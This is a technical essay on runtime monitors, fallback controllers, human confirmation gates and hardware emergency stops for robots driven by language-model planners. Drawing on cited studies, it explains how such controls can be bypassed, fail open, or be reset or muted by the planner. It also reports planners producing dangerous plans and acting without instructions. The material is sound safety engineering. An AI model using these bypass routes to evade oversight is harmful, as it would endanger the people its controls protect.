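The researchers tested ROSRV on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun that could shoot the vehicle itself. A monitor stored whether the gun's last reported angle was safe and dropped trigger messages when it wasn't. The gun could still fire at the ground but no longer at the vehicle. In the published rule, the stored value sensibly starts as "unsafe", but a "safe" value never expires. If the gun's angle sensor stopped reporting after a safe reading, the monitor would keep allowing the gun to fire even as it turned towards the vehicle.

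With more than ten nodes, ROSRV delayed messages by a few milliseconds. All its monitors ran in one process, which could become a bottleneck on a larger robot. ROSRV also identified senders by network address, so it couldn't tell a trusted program from a hostile one on the same computer. Nobody had formally verified ROSRV.

### Switching to a fallback controller

Blocking a command is not enough when a robot is moving fast towards an obstacle. The Simplex architecture, which engineers have used in aircraft and robots, has two controllers and a decision module. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The safe controller is slower, but engineers have verified that it keeps the robot out of danger. The decision module regularly checks the robot's state and chooses which controller to use.

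Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built a programming framework around this idea. The developer defines a set of safe states, and the decision module runs once in every period Δ. It follows two rules:

- If the advanced controller is in charge and any possible commands could take the robot out of the safe states within 2Δ, the safe controller takes over.
- If the safe controller is in charge and the robot has reached a smaller set of "safer" states, the advanced controller gets control back. From these states, no commands can take the robot out of the safe states within 2Δ.

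The look-ahead is 2Δ because one period can pass before the next check, and the safe controller may take up to another period to start. Suppose the workshop robot's top speed is half a metre per second. If Δ is 100 milliseconds, the robot can travel 10 centimetres in 2Δ, so the switch has to come 10 centimetres earlier than the braking distance alone would require. If Δ is 500 milliseconds, the margin grows to 50 centimetres, and the robot will move very slowly through much of a crowded workshop.

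The safety proof uses an invariant. Either the safe controller is in charge and the robot is in a safe state, or the advanced controller is in charge and nothing it can do during the next Δ will take the robot out of the safe states. Every run of the decision module preserves this invariant, provided that the safe controller alone would keep the robot safe forever and that both controllers run at least once per Δ. The only information the proof needs about the advanced controller is a list of the commands it can issue, so that controller could be a neural network or a program bought from another company.

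Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a surveillance drone with known, stationary obstacles and no wind. One route took 14 seconds with SOTER, compared with 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, which could hit obstacles. In 104 hours of simulation, the drone flew about 1,500 kilometres, with the advanced controller in control for more than 96 per cent of the time. The safe controller took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours.

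In each of these crashes, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer didn't run the safe controller in time. The theorem was still correct, because it assumes that the controllers run on schedule, and the ordinary operating system timers in the experiment didn't guarantee this. The researchers believe that a real-time operating system would prevent such crashes, but they left that for future work.

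*SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) later implemented the framework for ROS and tested it on simulated surveillance with several robots. A workshop team would have to change the second switching rule for a safety stop, because SOTER hands control back as soon as the robot's state is safe enough, without waiting for a person to reset the stop.

### A verified supervisor for nuclear inspection

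*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) combines a monitor with proofs about the monitor's logic. The robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, visits inspection points in a nuclear waste store. The standard ROS navigation software drives it, and a separate safety program must stop it immediately when an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres.

The safety program reads the laser scanner and records the fact `too_close` if the smallest distance falls below the limit. This fact triggers the program's only plan, which sends a stop message. An interceptor between the navigation software and the wheels normally forwards speed commands, but after a stop message it sends zero speed instead.

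The researchers verified two of these parts. A model checker checked the safety program's possible executions and proved that whenever the program holds the fact `too_close`, it eventually holds `stopped`. The researchers also modeled the interceptor in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. The tool proved that after a stop request, the model outputs zero speed for every speed command, and that otherwise it forwards the command unchanged.

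Both proofs are weaker than the requirement. The robot must stop "immediately", but the model checker can't express deadlines, so the proved property uses "eventually" instead. At half a metre per second, a delay of a tenth of a second lets the robot travel another 5 centimetres. The property also concerns only what the program has recorded, so it doesn't establish that the wheels have stopped turning.

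The interceptor on the robot is a Python program, and the proof covers only the Dafny model of it. In the model, the interceptor sends a zero-speed command only in reply to a new speed command. Suppose the navigation software sends "0.5 metres per second" and then crashes, and the wheel driver keeps applying the last speed it received. A stop request would set the model's flag, but the model would not send a zero-speed command. The Python program may handle this case correctly, but the proof doesn't show that.

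In simulation, the supervisor stopped the robot so often that the researchers had to change the navigation settings to keep its routes away from the walls. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into its path, and the robot stopped every time, though they don't report the number of trials. They acknowledge that stopping isn't safe everywhere, for instance beside a hazard. Forwarding resumes when the stop messages cease, so this isn't a safety stop in the sense used here.

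The design calls for a safety system with its own computer and sensors. In the prototype, the safety system shared a computer and laser scanner with the navigation software, so if the scanner had missed a barrel, both would have missed it.

### Monitoring contracts and embodied agents

A monitor can also check the node descriptions used in a proof about several nodes against the nodes' real behaviour. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026), engineers use a language called RCL to write a contract for each node, stating what the node may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Logical rules combine the contracts into properties of the whole robot. A tool called VANDA turns each contract into a monitor that can either enforce the contract or only log violations.

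For the workshop robot, the gate's contract might guarantee that the gate publishes a handover only after a confirmation with the same command number. If a software update broke this guarantee, the monitor would report the first violating handover. But the method starts with an engineer simplifying the robot's graph by hand, leaving out nodes that seem unimportant. If a team considered the recovery node harmless and left it out, that node would have neither a contract nor a monitor.

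Luckcuck and colleagues also cite the overhead of RoboSC, a related tool that generates controllers for ROS nodes. RoboSC lengthens the average controller cycle by 33.5 microseconds, or about 957 per cent. That increase would be small for a gate that handles fifty commands a second, which has 20,000 microseconds for each.

Other recent monitors target robots and software run by language models. AgentSpec lets developers write rules that a program enforces while an agent works, and its evaluation included a robot arm. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a larger "governance layer" between such an agent and the robot. The layer first checks whether the robot may use the requested skill in its current surroundings. It then allows, changes or refuses the request, or refers it to a person. During execution, a watcher checks for violations such as excessive force,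 and a recovery manager either retries, returns to an earlier state or hands over to a person.

In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions and rejected no authorised ones. Imitations of two earlier systems that check actions only before they start did equally well. The watcher also detected 61.3 per cent of the violations that arose during execution, while the imitations detected none because they had no watcher.

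The overall detection rate of 61.3 per cent is weak evidence of how well a real watcher would perform. In the simulation, the watcher detected each violation at random, with a probability that the researchers set between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the environment, and that averaged 0.6. When people came too close, the detection rate was only 24.8 per cent, mainly because the watcher ignored people except in the environment designated as shared with humans. With the probability set to 1 everywhere, overall detection rose to 96.4 per cent. The researchers had chosen lower settings to avoid false alarms, but they didn't report how many the higher setting would cause.

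The checks before each action took less than a microsecond in 99 per cent of cases. On a real ROS 2 robot, each message exchange would add roughly 100 to 500 microseconds, which is still shorter than a typical arm's control cycle of 1 to 10 milliseconds.

### Does monitoring make static proof unnecessary?

Even if a monitor can supervise an unverified neural network, the robot's software still needs analysis, because a command may bypass the monitor. In the trace `stop · back_away`, the gate's state machine was correct, but the command bypassed it. One limit that Ligatti and colleagues list is that a monitor may fail to enforce a rule if the program has direct access to a device and the monitor can't intercept that access.

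Qin and colleagues offer a proof that no request bypasses their governance layer. They assume that the hardware accepts commands only from the layer, and conclude that every command has passed the layer's checks. The forgotten path on the workshop robot violates that assumption. They also found no unchecked action in 240,000 decision logs, but a command that went around the layer might not appear in the layer's logs.

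The other designs need similar assumptions:

| Design | What must be true of its placement |
|---|---|
| BIP controller | No code inside or outside the modules reaches the hardware except through the modelled transitions |
| ROSRV | Every node registers with the substitute Master, and no node contacts the driver directly |
| SOTER | The advanced controller has no output that the decision module can't switch off |
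| Safe-ROS | Only the interceptor can send speeds to the wheels |
| Governance layer | The hardware accepts commands from no other source |

The team has to prove these facts with the cut condition, enforced permissions and an analysis of the driver, because a monitor can't establish them by watching the messages it receives. The team also has to analyse the monitor's own code.

Monitoring also discovers a fault only when it occurs, whereas a static check can find it before the robot leaves the factory. Relatedly, Schneider excludes compilers and theorem provers from his class of monitors because they have information about all of a program's possible executions.

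Static proof can't establish facts that can only be observed while the robot runs. For example, it may be possible to prove from the source code that the arm never extends when the measured distance is under half a metre, but not that the joiner is standing 45 centimetres away today.

A proof about the intended launch files would also miss the remapping that connects the gate to the simulated stop button. To catch it, the team could have the gate keep the motors off each morning until someone has pressed and released the real button. If the simulated button were connected, the gate would never receive "pressed", and the robot wouldn't start.

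Monitors are especially useful for checking the assumptions of a proof. The time limit δ in the latching formula was based on the assumption that a stop signal takes at most 20 milliseconds to reach the gate. If the computers' clocks agree closely enough, the gate can compare each message's time stamp with its own clock and halt the robot when a message arrives late. This prevents the robot from running for months after that assumption has stopped being true, though it doesn't prove that the next message will be on time.

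### Late, crashed and silent monitors

SOTER's 34 crashes illustrate why average delays are of limited use here. A guarantee needs an upper limit on the delay, but the figures reported for ROSRV, RoboSC and the governance layer are averages or typical values. If a gate usually responds in half a millisecond but takes 300 milliseconds once a day because another program is using the processor, the workshop robot can roll 15 centimetres further than the team calculated. The team therefore has to reserve processor time for the gate and show that the gate meets its deadline even when the planner is busiest.

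A monitor can also crash. The system then either continues without it (fails open) or stops (fails closed). As described, Safe-ROS fails open because its interceptor forwards speed commands unless it receives a stop message. If the safety program crashes or loses its connection, the robot keeps driving without supervision. The system would fail closed if the safety program instead sent "clear" many times a second and the interceptor sent zero speed whenever those messages stopped.

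Qin and colleagues' layer fails closed by default, which they note can itself cause failures when an action can't wait. A base on a level floor can stop, but an arm lowering a heavy plank onto the bench shouldn't let go, and a drone has to land. The team has to choose the response for each machine, and the component that carries it out must keep working after the monitor fails.

On the workshop robot, this component is the driver. Suppose the gate sends it a message at least every 20 milliseconds, and the driver cuts the current after 60 milliseconds of silence. If the gate crashes, the robot keeps moving for at most 60 milliseconds before it begins to brake, which is 3 centimetres of travel at half a metre per second. A shorter limit would reduce this distance, but shorter network delays would then halt the robot. If that happened several times a day, someone would probably raise the limit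 or disable it.

When the gate restarts, it has no record of whether anyone pressed the stop button while it was down, so it should begin in `stopped` and wait for a person's reset. SOTER similarly starts every module with the safe controller in charge. If the gate began in `ready`, a planner that could crash it could clear a safety stop by doing so.

A frozen gate can be harder to detect than a crashed one. Programmers often send the regular "still alive" message from a separate thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program. If the checking code gets stuck in a loop, that thread may keep sending the message. The checking code should send the message itself after each completed check, so that the driver stops receiving it when the checks stop.

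## How can software ensure that a human confirmation is not skipped or reused?

A true-or-false variable, the obvious way to program the `confirmed` state in the gate's state machine, records only that someone said yes. Suppose the joiner agrees to take the marking knife and the gate sets `confirmed = true`. The variable is still true if the planner then selects a chisel, or if an apprentice is standing at the bench ten minutes later. It also stays true after the handover unless a programmer remembered to write code that clears it.

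### A request, an answer and a single use

A stronger gate stores what the joiner agreed to. When the executor proposes the handover, the gate writes a request:

```
request 8041
action:      hand over
tool:        marking knife
place:       front of the bench
valid for:   20 seconds
conditions:  joiner faces the robot, no stop in force
```

The gate shows this text on a screen that no other program can write to. If the joiner presses "yes", a small device at the bench uses a secret key to sign a digest of the request, which is a short fingerprint computed from the request's data. Nobody can feasibly construct a different request with the same digest. The signature lets the gate verify that the answer came from the device.

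Just before the arm extends, the gate recomputes the digest from the handover it is about to start. It goes ahead only if this digest matches the signed one, the 20 seconds haven't run out, the conditions still hold and request 8041 is unused.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, describe weaker designs by the property each one lacks. They studied software agents that send emails and payments, but the designs have equivalents in the workshop:

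| Design | Missing property | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A "yes" in the planner's own chat window | Independence from the planner | The planner supplies the "yes" itself |
| A screen whose text the planner writes | Trusted display | The joiner reads "pencil" and gets the knife |
| A signed "yes" to the whole session | Binding and single use | A "yes" to the knife also covers the chisel |
| A one-time code | Binding | The code works for any command |
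| A screen that shows only some of the details | Complete display | The joiner sees the tool but not the place |

The team has to stop the planner from publishing on `/confirm` and from reading the device's key, so that it can't answer its own requests. A separate device may be unnecessary if the gate has its own screen and button. Kodathala and colleagues found that a second device had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer, although all the answers in their experiments came from simulated people and language models. The screen matters with or without a separate device, because a standard signing device doesn't display what it signs.

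A used confirmation must stay used after the software restarts. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* describes a system from 2026 that keeps a permanent record of each confirmation, so presenting the same one again returns the old record and creates no new permission. The workshop gate should write "used" to its disk before it starts the handover. Otherwise, if the power failed after the handover started but before the gate wrote the record, the robot might hand over the knife twice. If the power fails after the gate writes the record but before the handover starts, the joiner only has to confirm again.

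### The plan changes after the joiner agrees

The joiner says yes to request 8041. Five seconds later, the planner works out that the job needs a chisel and revises the plan. The executor now asks to hand over the chisel and attaches the signed answer. The digest of "hand over chisel" doesn't match, so the gate refuses, cancels request 8041 and shows a new one. Other changes fail at other checks:

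| Change after the "yes" | Why the gate refuses |
|---|---|
| The handover moves to the end of the bench, next to the apprentice | The digest differs |
| The arm is ready only after 25 seconds | The time limit has passed |
| The joiner turns away to answer the phone | A condition no longer holds |
| The planner repeats the handover | The request is already used |

The gate has to check the conditions just before the action, even when the plan is unchanged. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves an invoice payment and then blocks the supplier, which makes the approval invalid even though the payment is the same. This is more likely when the person is slow to respond. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an approval that was right when the system asked for it can be out of date by the time it arrives.

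The command has to match the approved one exactly, but measurements need some tolerance. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-use permission for a simulated 30-tonne excavator that takes orders from a language model. The permission is tied to the action, the exact motion, the operator's current rules and an expiry time. In all 52 starts that came about a second after approval, the joints had moved slightly, by up to 0.0033 radians, so an exact comparison would have rejected every one. The researchers allowed roughly 0.1 radians, a margin they derived from the limits of the joints and hydraulic cylinders.

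In tests of the interface, a system without checks sent 504 unauthorised commands, while the complete design sent none and accepted all 120 legitimate requests. Removing the freshness check let 72 unauthorised commands through, and removing either binding or the check for withdrawn permission let 48 through. Another version made all the checks at approval, but at the start of the motion it verified only that the permission was genuine, unexpired and unused. It let 120 unauthorised commands through, for much the same reason as the check-then-use flaw in Linux.

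### What can a proof establish?

The team can now state the property precisely as a requirement that every blade handover uses up a valid confirmation for that handover, and no two handovers use the same one. Static analysis can prove that the gate's code has this property if confirmations have a protected type like `PermittedCommand` and starting a handover uses up its confirmation. Barke and Murali suggest session types for rules of this kind. A session type specifies which messages a program may send and in what order, so a checker can reject code that uses an answer twice or without a matching request.

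The exchange between gate and device needs its own proof because messages can arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, to prove binding and single use under three stated assumptions. When they dropped those assumptions, violations appeared. Heydari Shahna and colleagues proved by hand that each permission starts at most one motion. Their proof assumes a trustworthy clock and sensors, unforgeable signatures, and that no withdrawal of permission can interrupt the gate between its check and the start of the motion. It also assumes that only the gate can command the actuators, which is the cut condition again.

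A signature shows that the joiner's device signed request 8041, but the apprentice could have pressed the button. The signature also doesn't show that whoever pressed it had the right to confirm. *Provable Authority* (2026) requires the approver to have independent authority for the transaction, because approval can't make up for a lack of it. The gate therefore needs a list of who may confirm what. No analysis of the software can show that the joiner read or understood the screen.

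### Do people read what they confirm?

In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021), users seemed to grow more confident in the automation as they used it, and some relied on it without recognising its limits. Their ratings of their own awareness didn't match the number of objects they had missed. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Novices, intermediates and experts differed in when they intervened and how they decided to, so a test with the robot's developers may be a poor guide to how the joiner would respond.

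These people were supervising a robot continuously, whereas the joiner answers an occasional question, which is closer to reviewing a software agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking what an agent had done. With the existing display, they missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result for 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while missing defects because they ran only generic checks.

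According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several things at once and when their shift is ending. A joiner gluing up a drawer at the end of a shift, with a robot that has brought the right tool all week, meets all three conditions. Experience may not help much, since *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that both experts and novices become complacent.

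### Should the robot ask rarely or always?

The argument for asking a human to confirm everything is that planners judge danger poorly. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 23 models. The best planner failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4 per cent of the tasks but produced dangerous plans for 28.3 per cent. Planners also don't reliably ask for help. In a fruit-cutting task in *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), some recognised the hazard to a person in every trial and continued without asking.

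The argument for asking for confirmation rarely is that people stop reading the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched off the approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not explain enough about what the command would do. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking about every action can be less safe than asking about only some, because each question uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Its evidence comes from a model of how reviewers tire, not from tests with people.

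In an invented example, a robot runs forty errands a day with four actions each. If it always asks for confirmation, it asks the joiner 160 questions a day. If it asks only about blades, it might ask five. Suppose the joiner catches 90 per cent of the bad requests among five questions but only 40 per cent among 160. Asking only about blades then prevents more accidents if blades account for more than 44 per cent of the dangerous actions (0.40 ÷ 0.90). The workshop has a fixed inventory and few hazards, so a short list can probably cover most of them. A household robot faces hazards that nobody listed, so the case for asking rarely is much weaker there.

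A robot can also defer to a person when it lacks information, as SafeGate does. Obi and colleagues found that SafeGate deferred on 4.8 per cent of the safe commands, compared with 48.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now older models. But on ambiguous commands, where a question was the right response, SafeGate asked only 28.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.3 per cent for GPT-4o. An answer to such a question isn't a confirmation. If the joiner says that the bottle contains glue, SafeGate repeats its analysis with that information, but the joiner hasn't agreed to any particular action.

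Whatever the rate, the team can test whether the joiner is paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors. The gate could occasionally prompt the joiner to confirm a tool that nobody requested, and refuse the handover whatever the answer. The paper also recommends that whoever approves an action should not benefit from the approval. This is impossible in a one-person workshop, where the joiner who confirms the handover also wants the knife.

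### One confirmation for several actions

The robot could ask less often if one answer covered several actions. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a person signs a mandate that lists what an agent may do, when the mandate expires and which actions still need fresh approval. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots. In its example, a hospital robot has a signed mission to take a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera detects a notice redirecting all packages to Station 103. The notice may be genuine, but only the operator or a supervisor can change the destination, so the robot has no permission to deliver to Station 103.

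The joiner could sign a mandate that lets the robot fetch up to six clamps that morning. Kodathala and colleagues require such a mandate to limit the number of uses and to fix every detail it doesn't explicitly leave open. Fetching blades should stay on the list of actions that need fresh approval, because at nine o'clock the joiner can't know whether they will be looking at the arm at eleven.

### No answer, or a change of mind

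If the joiner doesn't answer, the request expires and the gate treats this as a no. The robot is still holding a knife, so the plan needs a branch for this case, such as putting the knife in a tray on the bench. Waiting for an answer must not set off the recovery routine. The gate also has to limit repeated questions. In *ResponsibleRobotBench*, GPT-4o asked for help in 88 trials and this rescued 80 of them, but 80 of its 168 requests were repeats. Kodathala and colleagues propose merging duplicates and locking out a requester after repeated refusals.

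The joiner may also withdraw consent while the arm is moving, so the gate can check before each speed command that consent is still valid. If the joiner then agrees again, old commands still in the queue could run. Version numbers help prevent this, as they did with the conveyor. *NavGPT-3* (2026) increases the number each time permission is withdrawn, so an old command stays invalid even after a new "yes".

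Stopping a robot as soon as its authorisation is withdrawn can be unsafe. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, give the example of a robot that loses its authorisation while lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. Halting there could cause the injury the rule is meant to prevent. They propose that the robot first bring the patient to a supported position, then call a qualified person, and make a controlled stop if nobody comes within a set time. They have no test data for this proposal.

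In the excavator simulations, the operator closed the dumping site while the machine was already swinging or emptying its bucket. When the gate checked permission only at the start, up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil landed in the closed site. With a check every 10 milliseconds, none did if the closure came before dumping began, and at most 0.33 cubic metres did if it came later. Freezing the excavator's commanded position reduced the spill to 0.24 cubic metres. But when the machine was swinging with a full bucket, freezing overloaded the swing drive and made the machine swing back by up to 24.9 degrees. A planned, smooth stop kept this to 0.05 degrees. The researchers paused the simulation while computing that stop, which took a median of 142 milliseconds, whereas a real excavator would have kept moving during that time.

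The workshop robot's correct response depends on how far the handover has got. If the joiner steps back while the arm is extending, the arm should halt and fold back. A handover robot described in *Timely Negotiation and Correction of Shared Intentions With Body Motion* (2019) similarly breaks off its reach when the person turns or walks away. If the joiner is already gripping the knife, the arm should keep still, because folding back could pull the blade through their hand. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends approving these responses in advance and testing them by withdrawing permission at random moments. The retreat must go through the gate like any other motion, so the gate's rules must permit it without a confirmation. Otherwise, a developer will be tempted to build a path around the gate.

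### Robots that start without an instruction

In the cases so far, someone has asked the robot to do something. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements, without first producing a list of steps. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested what six of these models do when the instruction is missing or meaningless. They ran all the tests in one simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, and started each model from the same 200 arrangements of the objects.

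With an empty instruction, all six models moved the arm in every trial. Five of them completed one of the kitchen tasks, such as putting the bowl on the plate, in 30.5 to 94 per cent of trials. The sixth rarely completed a task, but it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 trials. The researchers also gave two of the models impossible instructions such as "paint the cabinet red". Both models moved every time, and they completed some other task in 61 and 73 per cent of trials. When the instruction named a different task that was possible, they carried it out in 92 and 96 per cent of trials. The instruction therefore determined which task the models did, but they moved whatever it was. This is probably because their training data pair every instruction with a movement, so they never see an example in which the right response is to wait.

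The researchers ran three remedies and calculated the effect of a fourth, blocking empty instructions, from the recorded trials:

| Remedy | When the instruction names no task | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction | Stopped none of the six models | One model's success on real tasks fell from 75.5% to 1% |
| Hold the arm if the first planned movements are nearly the same as for an empty instruction | Held it in 96–100% of trials for five models and 66–100% for the sixth | The sixth model's success fell from 96% to 73.5% |
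| Train the model to hold still | No task completed, but the arm stayed within 5 cm in anything from 1% to 100% of trials, depending on the training run and the input | Still started every time the instruction named an absent object |
| Block all movement when the instruction is empty | Stops every start with an empty instruction | Lets "do something" and "xxx" through |

The last remedy is the easiest to build, but it would leave most of the problem unsolved. One model completed a task in 188 of 200 trials when given an empty instruction, and in 180 when told to "do something". Jang and colleagues conclude that the guarantee must come from outside the models they tested.

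The workshop gate can provide part of this protection by stopping the robot unless a task is permitted. In *NavGPT-3*, the last filter before the motors outputs a stop whenever no command belongs to a currently permitted task. With such a filter, a robot without an open task stands still, whatever its model produces. But if the joiner asks for a tool that isn't there, the task is open and the model may pick up the knife instead. The gate also can't check for a "hand over" action, because the robot's movements carry no such labels. The team has to write the rule in terms of what sensors can measure: while the gripper holds a blade, the arm may not reach over the joiner's side of the bench without a valid confirmation.

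## Why are emergency stops built outside the planner, and can they act in time?

So far, the workshop robot's stop button has only sent a signal to the gate, which blocks further commands. This fails if the gate, the driver or a computer they run on fails. Industrial machines have a stop button that depends on none of them. It acts on a separate circuit that cuts power to the motors, so the robot stops regardless of what the planner sends.

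### A circuit in the motors' power supply

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design from Siemens. The stop button has two channels, and an input module compares them to detect a fault in either. A fail-safe controller, a small industrial computer built for safety functions, evaluates the signal and then opens two contactors, heavy electrical switches in the motors' supply. Opening either one cuts the power, and the controller monitors both. Contactors normally stay closed only while a control current flows, so a broken control wire also stops the machine.

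This circuit would have protected the joiner from the forgotten path. Recovery would still have published "back away" and the driver would have accepted it, but the motors would have had no power.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories:

| Category | What happens | On the workshop robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The circuit removes power at once | The contactors open, and brakes or friction halt the wheels |
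| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then the circuit removes power | The wheel motors slow the base, then the contactors open |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine, and the power stays on | The robot stands still with its motors powered |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because category 2 leaves the motors powered. Category 1 can halt a fast robot sooner than category 0 if the motors brake harder than friction does. But the software that controls the braking may itself have failed, so the safety circuit needs its own timer to cut the power even if the robot hasn't slowed down.

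ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to latch until a person resets it and to override all other functions in every operating mode. The standard treats the emergency stop as an addition to other protection, partly because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button. If that takes one second, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.5 metres before the circuit receives a signal.

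### How often may the circuit fail?

ISO 13849-1 rates safety functions from performance level (PL) a to e by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour. PL c allows fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours, PL d fewer than one per million, and PL e fewer than one per ten million. Engineers calculate the level from how much of the circuit is redundant, how long its components last, what share of dangerous failures it detects, and how well it prevents a single cause, such as heat, from disabling both channels.

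The Siemens design reaches PL e, with a calculated 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. A fleet of 15,500 such machines running day and night would have about one dangerous failure a year. The calculation is possible because manufacturers know how many switching cycles a contactor lasts. Nobody has comparable data for a task planner, whose failures depend on what people ask it to do.

The figure covers component failures but not design mistakes. If an electrician connects the arm's motors to a second supply that bypasses the contactors, the arm will keep moving after an emergency stop, even though the circuit still has an excellent rating. The team can find a forgotten path like this by pressing the button and measuring whether every motor loses power.

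ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, specifies which safety functions a robot needs. Its 2011 edition generally required PL d and a redundant design for all of them. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition gives each function its own default level:

| Function | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions cease | PL c |
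| Protective stop | The hazardous functions covered by the protective device cease | PL d |
| Enabling function | A protective stop | PL d |
| Reduced speed | The robot moves at no more than 250 mm/s | PL d |

The emergency stop has the lowest level of the four, presumably because it is a backup, whereas people rely on a light curtain every time they step through it. A designer may deviate from the defaults after a more extensive risk assessment. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard form a separate class with lower requirements, usually PL b.

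Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20 required safety functions in the new Part 1, up from a few in 2011. The contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) includes restart interlocks, limits on stopping time and distance, and single point of control, which the workshop robot lacked. The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public, so it doesn't cover household robots.

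### EU law on machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, requires that faults and errors in a control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations. Stop controls must have priority over start controls, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command. The Regulation doesn't prescribe a separate circuit, but it is hard to see how a manufacturer could meet these requirements with a stop that runs through a language model.

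Control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must also not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. If software performs a safety function, these systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the records must be kept for a year. For all machines, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot therefore must not learn to shorten its own safety distances. The Regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it isn't clear whether a planner counts if its language model no longer changes after delivery.

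Keeping the stop outside the planner also has a legal advantage. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It must also assess machinery that contains such a learning system if the system performs a safety function. A planner that performs no safety function should not trigger this requirement.

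The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive. The original text gave 14 January, and IBF Solutions lists the correction. The EU recognised the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive. Manufacturers who follow the standard can presume that they meet the directive's requirements that it covers.

The requirements for AI are still changing. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead. According to the amendment's recitals on EUR-Lex, these should apply by 2 August 2028.

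### What does the circuit leave to the software proof?

With the circuit in place, the team can show that the motors have no power during an emergency stop without proving anything about the planner, executor, gate or recovery routine. The trusted base for this claim, meaning everything that must work correctly for it to hold, shrinks to the button, the fail-safe controller, the contactors and the wiring between them. Stopping the robot also depends on the brakes. Several dangers fall outside the claim.

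When power returns after an emergency stop, the robot can move off on an old command. This happens if the driver has stored the last speed it received, or if the executor has kept publishing "roll forward" throughout the stop, and the joiner then resets the button and presses start. The team still has to prove that the driver starts from zero speed and that the gate discards every command and approval from before the stop.

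The reset may also pass through software. In the humanoid cell that Ding and colleagues built, the operator acknowledges a stop on a screen. If another program can send the same message as the screen, a planner on the same network could reset the robot. A wired reset button avoids this. European Union rules don't require a person to approve every restart, because they let a machine in automatic mode restart after a stoppage without human intervention if this creates no hazard.

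Changing the operating mode can switch off protection. For example, a maintenance mode might disable a light curtain so that a technician can work near the arm. The Regulation then allows hazardous functions only while someone holds down a control and the risk is reduced. It also requires the mode selector to disable all other modes. The selector can be a lockable switch or another method, such as a software menu. If the planner can also select the mode, the proof has to treat a mode change as an actuator command.

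Muting suspends a sensor for a short time so that material can pass. For example, the workshop robot might have to drive through a light curtain at the storeroom door. If a message from the robot mutes the curtain, the planner can mute it at any time, perhaps as an apprentice walks in. Separate sensors that detect the robot at the door should trigger the muting instead, and it should end after a few seconds.

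Shared hardware can undo the separation. If the fail-safe controller accepts new programs over the robot's network, a program on the planner's computer might replace the controller's logic. A shared laser scanner, as in the nuclear inspection prototype, is another weak point. Duplicate parts can also fail together, and in a second calculation for the Siemens design, the engineers assumed that 10 per cent of failures in the redundant parts have a common cause.

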